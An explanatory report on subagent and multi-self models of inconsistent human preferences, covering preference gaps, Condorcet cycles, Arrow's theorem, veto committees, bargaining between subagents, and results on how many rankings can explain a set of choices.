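# What subagent models of the mind predict about inconsistent human preferences

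## Coherent preferences and three explanations of incoherence

Subagent models of the mind treat a person as several parts, called subagents, each with its own consistent preferences, which together determine what the person does. Economists usually call these parts "selves". A multi-self model is any model in which a person's choice comes from two or more preference orderings and a rule for combining them. This aggregation rule might be a majority vote, a requirement of unanimity or a random pick of which part decides. People sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and their choices can also change with the wording of a question or with mood and setting. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed multi-self models because a single agent with one stable set of preferences should not choose in these ways.

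A woman who eats at the same canteen every weekday picks the salad over the fries on Monday and the fries over the salad on Thursday, at the same prices and with the same appetite. On a subagent account, one part of her cares about health and another about pleasure. What each part wants stays the same, but their relative influence changes between Monday and Thursday. On a noise account, she has one fixed ranking, with the salad slightly above the fries, and Thursday's choice is an error. On a bounded-rationality account, she also has one set of goals, but she pursues them with limited attention, information or computation. She chose the fries on Thursday because they were at the front of the counter and she took the first thing that was good enough.

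All three explanations fit her two lunches, but they differ on what would change her behaviour. If her inconsistency comes from slips, a much better salad should make them rarer. If it comes from the counter's layout, more time to choose should weaken that effect. If she has a health-minded part, a reminder of her last blood test should strengthen it, although the reminder would also affect a single agent who had forgotten the result.

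### Preferences and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison. Someone prefers tea to coffee (tea ≻ coffee) when she rates tea as better, and is indifferent between them (tea ~ coffee) when she rates them as equally good. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as" and covers both cases.

People have long disputed whether a preference is anything more than a pattern in someone's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, while "mentalists" hold that preferences are mental states that help cause choices. On Samuelson's view, a subagent is at most a convenient summary of complicated behaviour. On the mentalist view, how many sets of preferences a person has is a fact beyond the person's choices, and other evidence can bear on it.

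Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A diner who can rank every pair of dishes on the menu, ties included, has complete preferences over the menu. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct has a preference gap if she neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent between them. Some gaps would close with more information or thought, which suggests a single agent who has not finished thinking. Others persist because the person cannot compare the advantages of the two options on a common scale, and a subagent model is better suited to explaining these.

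Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. The usual argument that rationality requires this is the money pump, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A, and a dealer lets her swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 10 cents each time. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she keeps paying for swaps regardless of what she has already paid, but a real collector might well refuse.

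A single agent can produce a preference cycle without inner conflict. In an example by the philosopher George Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, since the other colours look equally attractive to her. Likewise, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Positing one subagent per colour does not yet give a subagent model, because a subagent has to be consistent and her taste in red balls alone is intransitive. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, but the one in box 3 seems just as good to her as either.

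A single buyer who notices only large differences fits the case exactly. Suppose the red, green and blue balls have true values of 2, 1 and 0 in box 1, of 0, 2 and 1 in box 2, and of 1, 0 and 2 in box 3, and suppose she compares the boxes color by color and notices only differences of 2. She then prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. If she noticed every difference, she would be indifferent among the boxes, because each is worth 3 in total.

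A choice function lists what a person picks from each possible set of options. Someone who likes tea best, coffee second and juice third picks tea whenever it is available, and coffee when the choice is between coffee and juice. Her choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that an option chosen from a set is still chosen when any of the other options are removed. For example, if she picks tea when all three drinks are available, she should still pick tea when the juice runs out. Anyone who always picks the best option on one fixed, complete and transitive ranking satisfies IIA.

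Choices can look inconsistent when the options are described too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. She regards taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces as different acts, so a single consistent ranking can explain her choices without subagents. But someone free to redescribe the options after every awkward choice could make any behaviour look consistent, so the single-agent view can become as hard to refute as the subagent view.

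### How a gap differs from indifference

A person with either a gap or a tie in her preferences has no favourite, but she will still pick something if an experimenter forces her to choose. According to the textbook chapter *Rationality*, the difference is that an indifferent person can flip a coin and be equally satisfied with either result, while a person with a gap cannot settle the choice this way.

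A small bonus tests more sharply whether someone who prefers neither of two options is indifferent or has a preference gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person who is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist and finds neither better. The legal salary is then raised slightly. If she was indifferent, transitivity requires her to prefer the better-paid legal career to music, because she prefers it to the original legal career, which she ranked equal with music. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent. A gap can remain after a small bonus, though a large enough one may close it. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences as early as 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

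A single scale of value therefore cannot represent preferences with gaps of this sort. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two friends who must share a pizza. They jointly prefer pepperoni to mushroom but rank neither against anchovy. If the missing rankings were ties, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, which contradicts the friends' preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

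Philosophers disagree about what the bonus test shows. Some think the options are comparable and the chooser does not know enough about them. Others think "at least as good as" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. In experiments, a tie plus random error can also look much like a gap.

### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

On the noise account, a person has one fixed preference ordering but makes random errors in carrying it out. In a tremble model she errs at the same rate in every choice, while in a Fechner model she errs more often when the options are close in value. In the Fechner model, she picks A over B whenever u(A) − u(B) + ε is above zero, where u is her utility, a measure of how much she values an option, and ε is a random error that averages zero. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, she picks the better option 69% of the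 time when its utility is half a unit higher and about 98% of the time when it is two units higher. The tremble model has failed to explain experimental data, according to *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021), so the Fechner model is the more serious rival.

Suppose the woman choosing a career is exactly indifferent and the bonus is worth a tenth of a unit. With these numbers, the Fechner model predicts she will choose the improved legal career 54% of the time, up from 50% without the bonus. An experimenter would need something like a thousand repeated choices to tell those two rates apart reliably.

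Heavy noise is also hard to distinguish from indifference. A person who picks every option equally often might be very careless, or might be a perfect maximiser who likes them all equally. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) proposes an index of how rational random choices are. For tremble models, the index falls as the error rate rises to some point below one half, then rises again because the behaviour increasingly resembles indifference. Variation also need not be error. In the perturbed utility models that *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) examines, a person may vary her choices because she likes to randomise.

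In a random preference model, a person has several consistent orderings, each with a fixed probability. On each occasion she follows one of them, drawn at random, without error. For choices between lotteries, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes models that add a random error to a fixed utility from models in which the utility itself is random. It also separates both from differences between people. If half the canteen's customers always eat salad and half always eat fries, the till records look the same as if every customer chose each dish half the time, so group averages cannot show that any one person is divided.

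In the economics doctoral thesis *Conflicted Individuals*, Ferreira (2017) includes random preference models among those that can describe a person with "alternating preferences", where one of several preference orderings determines each decision. On that reading, the orderings belong to subagents who take turns. But the mathematics contains only a set of orderings and their probabilities, so it fits equally well a single person whose tastes fluctuate, such as someone whose appetite for sweet things comes and goes. It also doesn't specify whether an ordering still exists when it isn't determining a decision.

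A subagent theorist who wants the first reading must therefore add an assumption, for instance that the health-minded part is still present on Thursday and can object, bargain or hold out for a compromise. Ferreira's classification puts such models, in which all the orderings are active at once, in a separate category.

Subagents and bounded rationality can also be hard to tell apart. Ferreira describes a view from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten, on which cues in a person's surroundings determine which of many rules of thumb they use, and each rule serves a particular goal. This is bounded rationality if the rules are treated as shortcuts, but it can also be described as a set of subagents whose preferences are those goals, with the surroundings determining which one acts.

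### Where multi-self models come from

The idea of a divided person dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, which compares the soul to a charioteer driving one noble horse and one unruly one. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* that a man has as many social selves as there are groups of people whose opinion he cares about, and gave the example of a youth who is demure before his parents and swaggers among his friends. James's selves are closer to roles than to preference orderings. Later psychologists studied conflicting motives and identities, and some of their experiments suggest that reminding people of one identity rather than another can change how patient or cooperative they are.

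Economists needed models they could write as equations. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published a model that explained trouble with self-control as a conflict between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. A few years later, Thomas Schelling described people as collections of "values centers" that share beliefs and reasoning ability but want different things, with one in command at a time. Others borrowed from voting theory and treated a person's conflicting motives like citizens with conflicting preferences.

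A separate line of work began in January 2019 with Kaj Sotala's series of posts on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to improve their reasoning. The series drew on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. In *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, Sotala (2019) called the single goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that fails when the underlying details matter. He said this partly to criticize the forum's habit of blaming irrationality on cognitive biases. The same year, John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that a system with preference gaps can behave like a committee of consistent subagents, a claim he revised four years later.

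These writers do not all mean the same thing by "subagent". Sotala allows that the parts may be quite passive, just different sets of beliefs that one system consults one at a time. Such a part need not have preferences of its own, so evidence for it would not be evidence for subagents in the stricter sense that the economists' models require.

### When a subagent model earns support

All of these explanations are so flexible that fitting the data is weak evidence for any of them. Ferreira proves that perfectly consistent choices could also have come from a majority vote among several different preference orderings, so consistency is not evidence against subagents. The noise account is just as flexible. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.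 Noise can explain nearly all the reversals in the published literature if errors need only be symmetric and people with different tastes may make different errors. It can explain a narrower range if errors are assumed to be independent of tastes, so the noise account, too, depends on extra assumptions for its specific predictions.

From here on, this report treats a subagent model as supported when it rules out something that a rival model allows, and that thing does not happen. Suppose the woman in the canteen picks salad and fries equally often, and the canteen then adds an identical salad at a small discount. If both her parts like saving money, a model in which they take turns rules out her ever buying the full-price salad. A simple Fechner model predicts that she will buy it more than rarely, because the two salads are so close in value. If over many lunches she never pays full price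 but still wavers between the discounted salad and fries, her choices support the turn-taking model over the simple Fechner model.

How much this shows depends on which rival explanations remain. A defender of noise can reply that people make fewer errors when two options differ in only one respect, and a defender of bounded rationality can add that such comparisons are easy. Both replies are reasonable and can be tested on other choices. Fluctuating tastes would also rule out buying the full-price salad, so her purchases would favor several preference orderings over one ordering with independent errors, but would not show whether those orderings belong to subagents.

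## How a group of consistent subagents can produce inconsistent choices

Suppose a diner choosing a pizza has three subagents, each with a complete and transitive ranking of the toppings:

- The pepperoni fan ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last.
- The anchovy fan ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom last.
- The mushroom fan ranks mushroom first, anchovy second and pepperoni last.

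If the subagents decide by majority vote, the diner picks pepperoni over mushroom, because only the mushroom fan objects. She picks mushroom over anchovy, with only the anchovy fan objecting, and anchovy over pepperoni, with only the pepperoni fan objecting. Her choices go in a circle even though each subagent is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in the eighteenth century, and they are now called Condorcet cycles.

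If every subagent has to agree, the diner has no preference between any two toppings, because at least one subagent would object to any swap. She therefore has three preference gaps and keeps whichever pizza she already has. If a randomly chosen subagent decides each time, she picks pepperoni over mushroom, mushroom over anchovy, and anchovy over pepperoni, each with a probability of two-thirds.

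| Aggregation rule | Pepperoni or mushroom | Mushroom or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Always pepperoni | Always mushroom | Always anchovy |
| Unanimity | Keeps what she has | Keeps what she has | Keeps what she has |
| Random pick of who decides | Pepperoni 2/3 of the time | Mushroom 2/3 of the time | Anchovy 2/3 of the time |

The same three subagents therefore produce a strict cycle, a refusal to swap or a steady wavering, depending on the aggregation rule. Knowing that the diner has three subagents isn't enough to predict any of these without specifying the rule. The economics blogger Vienneau (2015), in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, suggests applying a wider range of voting procedures to multiple selves, and each procedure would give its own predictions. Even the order of the votes matters. If the diner takes a majority vote between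 two toppings and then another between the winner and the third, the topping she considers last always wins.

Whether a cycle occurs also depends on the subagents' rankings. If the mushroom fan moves anchovy to last place, the majority prefers pepperoni to mushroom and both to anchovy, so the cycle disappears. Three subagents can rank three toppings in 216 ways, and only 12 of these, or about 6%, produce a majority cycle. A majority model allows cycles, but it would be odd to say that it predicts them in general.

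### Arrow's theorem inside one person

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that trouble of this kind is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A against B.
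- No single member's preferences always prevail.

Economists often call the condition about A and B "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). A different condition, on choice functions, has the same name and concerns what one person picks when options are removed.

Majority voting can violate transitivity, and requiring unanimity can violate completeness. Picking one subagent at random to decide always produces a consistent ranking, but it is only that subagent's ranking, and the next pick may produce a different one. A points system can violate independence. Suppose each subagent gives two points to its favourite topping, one to its second choice and none to its last. With the original rankings, all three toppings score 3. If the mushroom fan then moves anchovy from second place to last, pepperoni scores 4 and mushroom still scores 3. The diner now prefers pepperoni to mushroom, although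 none of her subagents has changed how it ranks those two.

Writers had compared the mind to a quarrelling assembly long before Arrow. Bismarck remarked that Faust complained of having two souls, while he himself had a whole squabbling crowd (quoted in Vienneau 2009). Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) formalized the comparison in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker". Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that theories of individual choice avoid the problems of theories of group choice. Someone who judges jobs by pay, interest and location has three rankings to combine, and Arrow's conditions apply to these rankings as they do to those of three voters.

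The difficulty also arises when the parts have incomplete rankings. *Plural identities and preference formation* studies a person whose values leave some pairs of options unranked. Under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity still dictates the person's preferences, even over pairs that it does not rank itself.

Arrow's theorem may have limited relevance to subagents within one person, for two reasons. First, Arrow required a rule that works for every combination of rankings, but a person has only one combination at a time, and majority voting produces a consistent ranking for most combinations. Second, his framework uses only rankings and ignores how strongly each member cares. There is no agreed way to compare the strength of two voters' wishes, but a person may well be able to tell that she wants pepperoni more than she minds missing mushroom.

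If she can, her subagents' utilities can be added up. If the points count as utilities and the pepperoni fan gets one and a half times the weight of the others, pepperoni scores 4, mushroom 3.5 and anchovy 3. As long as the weights stay fixed, the diner has one utility function and chooses as a single consistent agent would. This kind of model explains inconsistency only if the weights change, so its predictions depend on what changes them.

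### A committee in which every member has a veto

In a 2019 argument about the unanimity rule, John Wentworth considered a pizza eater who will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but will gladly swap either for a pizza with both. A utility function could give pepperoni and mushroom the same value, but that would make the eater indifferent, and Wentworth assumes an indifferent person is willing to swap back and forth whenever swapping is free. A committee of two would produce these refusals if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve any change.

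Wentworth generalised this to any cycle-free preferences over finitely many options. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with all the preferences the person does have, and every member has a veto. Where the person has a gap between two options, some members rank one higher and some rank the other higher, so a swap in either direction is vetoed. The committee therefore accepts exactly the swaps that the person accepts.

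A much smaller committee of subagents can usually produce the same preferences. Mathematicians call the smallest number needed the order dimension of the preferences. The diner with three subagents has a gap between every pair of toppings, but two subagents can produce the same gaps if one ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third, and the other ranks them in reverse. An observer therefore can't tell from her refusals to swap whether she has three subagents or two.

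Some patterns require three members. Suppose someone is choosing among the six pizzas with one or two of three toppings, pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, and she always accepts an extra topping but refuses every other swap. She won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom with anchovy, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. That member cannot also rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with anchovy. If it did, it would rank pepperoni above mushroom with anchovy, mushroom with anchovy above mushroom, mushroom above pepperoni with anchovy, and pepperoni with anchovy above pepperoni, which is a circle. The same holds for any two of the three refusals to trade a single topping for the other two, so each refusal needs its own member.

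The order dimension is the smallest number of subagents needed to reproduce a pattern of choices. Someone who has not yet learned enough about the toppings to rank them might refuse the same swaps without having any subagents. The construction does not settle the dispute over whether a committee describes only a person's behaviour or also how her mind is built.

A series of swaps accepted by a veto committee can never lead back to the start, because each swap makes at least one member better off and none worse off. A diner who kept paying to go from pepperoni to anchovy to mushroom and back to pepperoni would be evidence against a veto committee, though not against a majority vote. The veto committee instead predicts status quo bias, a tendency to keep what one has beyond what its value explains. Experiments on repeated choices between pairs provide evidence about cycles, and those that let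 people decline to choose provide evidence about gaps in preferences.

### Gambles and forced choices

Economists had a model similar to this committee before Wentworth. Robert Aumann began work on expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a general result for lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). They kept the other standard axioms, mainly transitivity, continuity (small changes in the probabilities do not abruptly reverse a preference) and independence (mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which of them the person prefers).

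Anyone who satisfies these axioms behaves as if she had a set U of utility functions and weakly preferred gamble p to gamble q exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Here p(x) is the chance that gamble p gives outcome x, so each sum is the expected utility of a gamble according to one utility function in the set. If we treat each utility function as a subagent, the set is a veto committee for gambles.

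The subagent model predicts that a diner can prefer a gamble to plain cheese without preferring any of its possible results to cheese, which swaps between pizzas could not reveal. Suppose her three subagents assign utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third toppings, and all assign 0.5 to cheese. She has a gap between cheese and each topping, because one subagent prefers the cheese and the other two prefer the topping. But a gamble with an equal chance of each topping has an expected utility of 1 for every subagent, so she prefers the gamble to cheese. A single agent who maximises expected utility cannot have these preferences, because if she prefers a gamble to cheese, she must also prefer at least one of its results to cheese. A single agent who enjoys gambling could have them, so an experimenter would need to check for that separately.

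Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense, but the number of subagents can still vary. Adding a fourth subagent whose utilities were the average of the pepperoni fan's and the anchovy fan's would change none of the diner's choices, because it would accept every gamble that both of them accept.

A veto committee also gives no answer when the person must choose and has no current option to keep. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) supplies one. It starts from a single preference with gaps and derives two complete preferences, which it interprets as those of two selves. One self judges an option by its worst expected utility over the probabilities she considers possible, and the other by its best. When she must choose despite a gap, the paper gives conditions under which she ranks options by a weighted average of these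 worst and best values. This makes forced choices predictable, but the weight comes from an extra assumption, not from the selves' unanimity.

### Path dependence and hidden states

A person's preferences sometimes depend on how she reached her current state. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look contradictory if we record only the cities, but not if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. She cannot move directly between these two states, so she has no preference between them, and a veto committee can represent that missing preference.

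Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Which trades a market accepts depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and prices alone do not show that distribution. A person might have a similar hidden state, such as how hungry she is, what she ate yesterday, or which of her subagents got its way last time.

Hidden states make the model more realistic but also much harder to refute. Suppose a diner swaps pepperoni for anchovy, anchovy for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni. A defender of the veto committee can say that having pepperoni at the end is a different state from having it at the start, because the diner now remembers the other two pizzas. Wentworth treated the case of a person who notices she is going in circles and stops in the same way: her visible choices formed a cycle, but her full state did not, because it included her memory. The ban on cycles is a real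 prediction only if the theorist says in advance which hidden states count, such as hours since the last meal, and how to measure them.

### Why a committee might close its own gaps

In 2023 Wentworth withdrew part of his earlier argument. Nate Soares, another writer on LessWrong, had persuaded him that a veto committee wastes opportunities and that its members would do better to make a deal. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, explains this with the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. John ranks the three toppings as the pepperoni fan does, and David ranks them as the anchovy fan does. Both put sausage first and cheese last.

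They receive three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. There are then 64 equally likely sequences of offers. The three columns on the right show how many of the 64 end with each pizza.

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | No contract | Simple contract | Randomised contract |
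|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Without a contract, John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In the simple contract, each agrees to give up his veto if the other does the same. The pair then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

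The simple contract is not always fair to David, who gets anchovy in 7 sequences instead of 9. With the utilities in the table, he still gains slightly overall. If he valued anchovy at 3.6, he would lose overall and should refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When the friends sign, a random draw decides who gives up his veto. With these offers, John should give his up for certain and David with a probability of two thirds. Anchovy then comes up as often as before, on average, and the only change is that 3 of the 64 sequences end in pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever their exact utilities.

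The trick works whenever a committee prefers B to A but has a gap between C and A and between C and B. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. If no three options are related this way, the remaining gaps behave like ties and a single utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that a committee free to make contracts will keep making them until a single utility function describes its preferences.

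The diner with three subagents and three toppings is an exception, because her subagents do not agree on how to rank any pair and so have nothing to gain from a deal. If she is also offered a larger pepperoni pizza at the same price, and all three subagents prefer it to the ordinary one, a deal becomes possible. The larger pizza is B, the ordinary one is A, and mushroom is C. The career choice with a small bonus has the same pattern, since a slightly higher legal salary did not close the gap. So the gaps that the bonus test detects are the ones that bargaining subagents should close.

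Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and name several weak points. The two friends in their example ignore future offers when they decide on a swap, yet sign a contract for the sake of future offers. This is odd for two far-sighted people, though it could describe preferences that evolution shaped in advance. The friends also share the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If they disagreed, there might be no pair of probabilities that suits both, although bets or insurance between them might help. When the offers are for specific swaps, accepting a worse pizza can be worthwhile in order to trade it later, and the value of holding each pizza changes as time runs out. The friends would then need to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking. The argument also assumes that negotiations don't break down.

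For a human being, enforcement seems to me the larger difficulty that these assumptions leave open.

Subagents can't enforce their deals in court as two traders can. If a health-minded part gives way on Monday in return for the other part giving way on Thursday, only habit or resolve can make the other part follow through.

### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

*Why Not Subagents?* was prompted by the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps to keep AI systems willing to shut down. In the comments on the post, he argued that the missed opportunities come from the veto rule, not the gaps. Suppose the friends have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap anchovy for pepperoni. With vetoes, they never leave mushroom. Thornley's Caprice Rule instead has them reject any sequence of swaps if another available sequence is at least as good for every member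 and better for at least one. Ending with mushroom is worse for both friends than ending with pepperoni, so they accept the anchovy. They may then keep it or go on to pepperoni. Either way, they avoid a missed opportunity and still have a preference gap between anchovy and the other two toppings.

If the friends do not know that pepperoni will come up, they may stay with mushroom and miss out. But Thornley points out that they then do not know what they have missed, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

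Wentworth answered that real agents are usually in between: they think ahead but do not know which offers will follow. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. In his example, careers are scored for love and money. Accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accounting job scores 0 and 11, and music scores 10 and 0. The chooser considers one career better than another only if it scores higher both with weights of 0.4 for love and 0.6 for money and with those weights reversed. She prefers the better-paid accounting job to the ordinary one but has a gap between music and either. She is then offered a choice between ordinary accounting and a gamble with a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting job. The gamble scores 4.26 against 6 for ordinary accounting on the weights that favour money, and 5.84 against 4 on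 the weights that favour love. Neither option scores higher on both, so the gap remains and she makes no mistake by her own standards whichever she picks.

Another commenter objected that an option must be better if it might turn out better and could never turn out worse. Thornley replied that "never worse" here includes results that the chooser cannot compare, and that the principle would create a cycle of preferences. Suppose the chooser cannot compare musical careers with legal ones, and a coin toss gives a slightly worse musical career on heads and a slightly better legal one on tails. By the commenter's principle, music beats this toss and the toss beats law. Law also beats a second toss, between a slightly worse legal career and a slightly better musical one, and the second toss beats music.

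Thornley conceded that, because earlier choices restrict later ones under the Caprice Rule, a person's gaps may gradually fill in as she faces more options. He thought this might take a very long time or never finish. He also granted that someone who follows the rule has no particular reason to protect her gaps.

Sami Petersen gave the reply a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a person may choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat earlier. He proved that someone who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty and with incomplete preferences.

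Petersen then asked whether such a person would end up acting as if her preferences were complete. He found that she would not if the available options stayed the same. If unforeseen options appear, some of her choices stop being arbitrary, but not all. When the options fall into classes, and she can compare options within a class but not across classes, at least one option from each class always remains open to an arbitrary choice.

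Wentworth objected that once the person has picked a plan, she acts as though she had complete preferences, so the rule merely completes her preferences at the start. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a ranking. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will arrive, but the next day it may set off towards the water.

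Petersen's results concern a single agent whose preferences have gaps. He did not claim that they carry over to a group of subagents, and he regarded collusion between subagents as a major initial obstacle to producing lasting gaps with such a group. A person with gaps but no subagents can keep them without ending up worse off if she plans ahead, but a person whose gaps come from subagents with vetoes should lose them if the subagents can bargain.

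### When bargaining should close a gap

Although the contract argument mainly concerns markets and machines, it therefore also predicts that a person's gaps should shrink when she expects a run of related choices, when her parts agree on at least one pair of options, and when those parts expect similar offers. The gaps should persist in one-off choices she did not expect.

Inconsistent choices should also persist when the subagents would gain nothing by committing to one option. In an example of Thornley's, a person chooses between law and music and could face either of two situations. In the first, a better legal career is open only to those who chose music, so she misses it if she chooses law. In the second, a better musical career is open only to those who chose law, so she misses it if she chooses music. If both situations are equally likely and she chooses law with probability p, her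 chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Her subagents therefore cannot reduce it by agreeing on law or on music.

A gap that closes with experience is weak evidence for bargaining, because a single agent who learns what she likes would close it too. An experimenter could distinguish learning from bargaining by having two groups of diners taste the same toppings equally often. One group would receive offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, and the other would receive only the first offer. Learning should close the gaps equally in both groups, whereas bargaining should close them only in the group that receives both offers, because each subagent can return the other's concession only in that group.

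Planning ahead could produce the same swaps as a bargain, so the experimenter would also need to make an offer that no further swaps follow. Suppose a diner in the group with both kinds of offer holds mushroom, and the experimenter offers her anchovy, telling her truthfully that this is the last swap. A planner with a gap in her preferences has nothing further to gain and may accept or refuse. If the diner's pepperoni-loving part has given up its veto and keeps its word, she accepts every time. Habit could also lead her to accept after many similar swaps, so the final offer would have to come early.

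## Mathematical results on whether multi-self models can be refuted

Suppose an observer knows what a diner picks from every possible menu of pizzas, but knows nothing about her subagents or how they settle disagreements. The most permissive multi-self model lets any subagent choose from any menu. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) worked out how much such a model can explain. A set of rankings, one for each subagent, explains her choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen pizza above everything else on the menu.

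A multi-self model with enough rankings can explain any choice. If each pizza on the menu has a subagent that ranks it first, then whatever the diner orders, that pizza's subagent could have been in charge. Kalai and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of rankings that could explain a person's choices, and considered the explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needed.

With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the diner's choices. Let b be any option she does not choose from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second, with the rest in any order. If she chooses something other than b from some menu, the ranking with that option on top explains her choice. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, because she doesn't choose b from the full one. The ranking with the missing option on top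 has b second, so b is the best of what is left.

Three toppings give four menus with a real choice: the three pairs and the full set. Each pair allows two picks and the full set allows three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. A single ranking explains only 6 of them, one for each way of ordering the toppings, but two rankings can explain any of the 24.

The diner who picks pepperoni over mushroom, mushroom over anchovy and anchovy over pepperoni might pick pepperoni when offered all three. Mushroom can then be b, so the two rankings, from best to worst, are pepperoni–mushroom–anchovy and anchovy–mushroom–pepperoni. The first ranking explains every choice except anchovy over pepperoni, which the second explains.

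### What a small number of subagents rules out

Two rankings can fail to explain the diner's choices once there are four options. Suppose she picks pepperoni from a menu of pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy and sausage. When only the mushroom runs out she picks anchovy, when only the anchovy runs out she picks sausage, and when only the sausage runs out she picks mushroom. One ranking must put pepperoni first to explain her pick from the full menu, so it can't explain the other three picks, where she passes over pepperoni. The second ranking must then explain all three, which requires anchovy above sausage, sausage above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. No consistent ranking can do that, so she needs a third subagent.

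This kind of failure becomes the norm as the number of options, N, grows. Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. If there are only N − 2 rankings, at least two options, a and b, come first on none of them, and we can label them so that at most half of the rankings put a above b. Suppose a menu contains a, b and the top option of every ranking that puts a above b. The diner can never choose a from it, because every ranking puts another option on the menu above a, either b or the ranking's own top option. So many menus fit this description that someone who chose at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. For 20 options, their formula implies that 18 rankings can explain fewer than 2 in every 1,000 choice functions.

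A theorist who gives a person two or three subagents has therefore made a strong claim, even without saying which of them decides when. Testing that claim is harder, because 20 options make more than a million menus. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, simulated a more realistic test with six options and six menus averaging about five options each. The simulation generated a thousand data sets by drawing one option at random from each menu. One ranking failed to explain 99.8% of the data sets, two rankings failed for 77.4%, three for 15.7% and four for 0.2%. A test of this size would almost never refute a model with four subagents.

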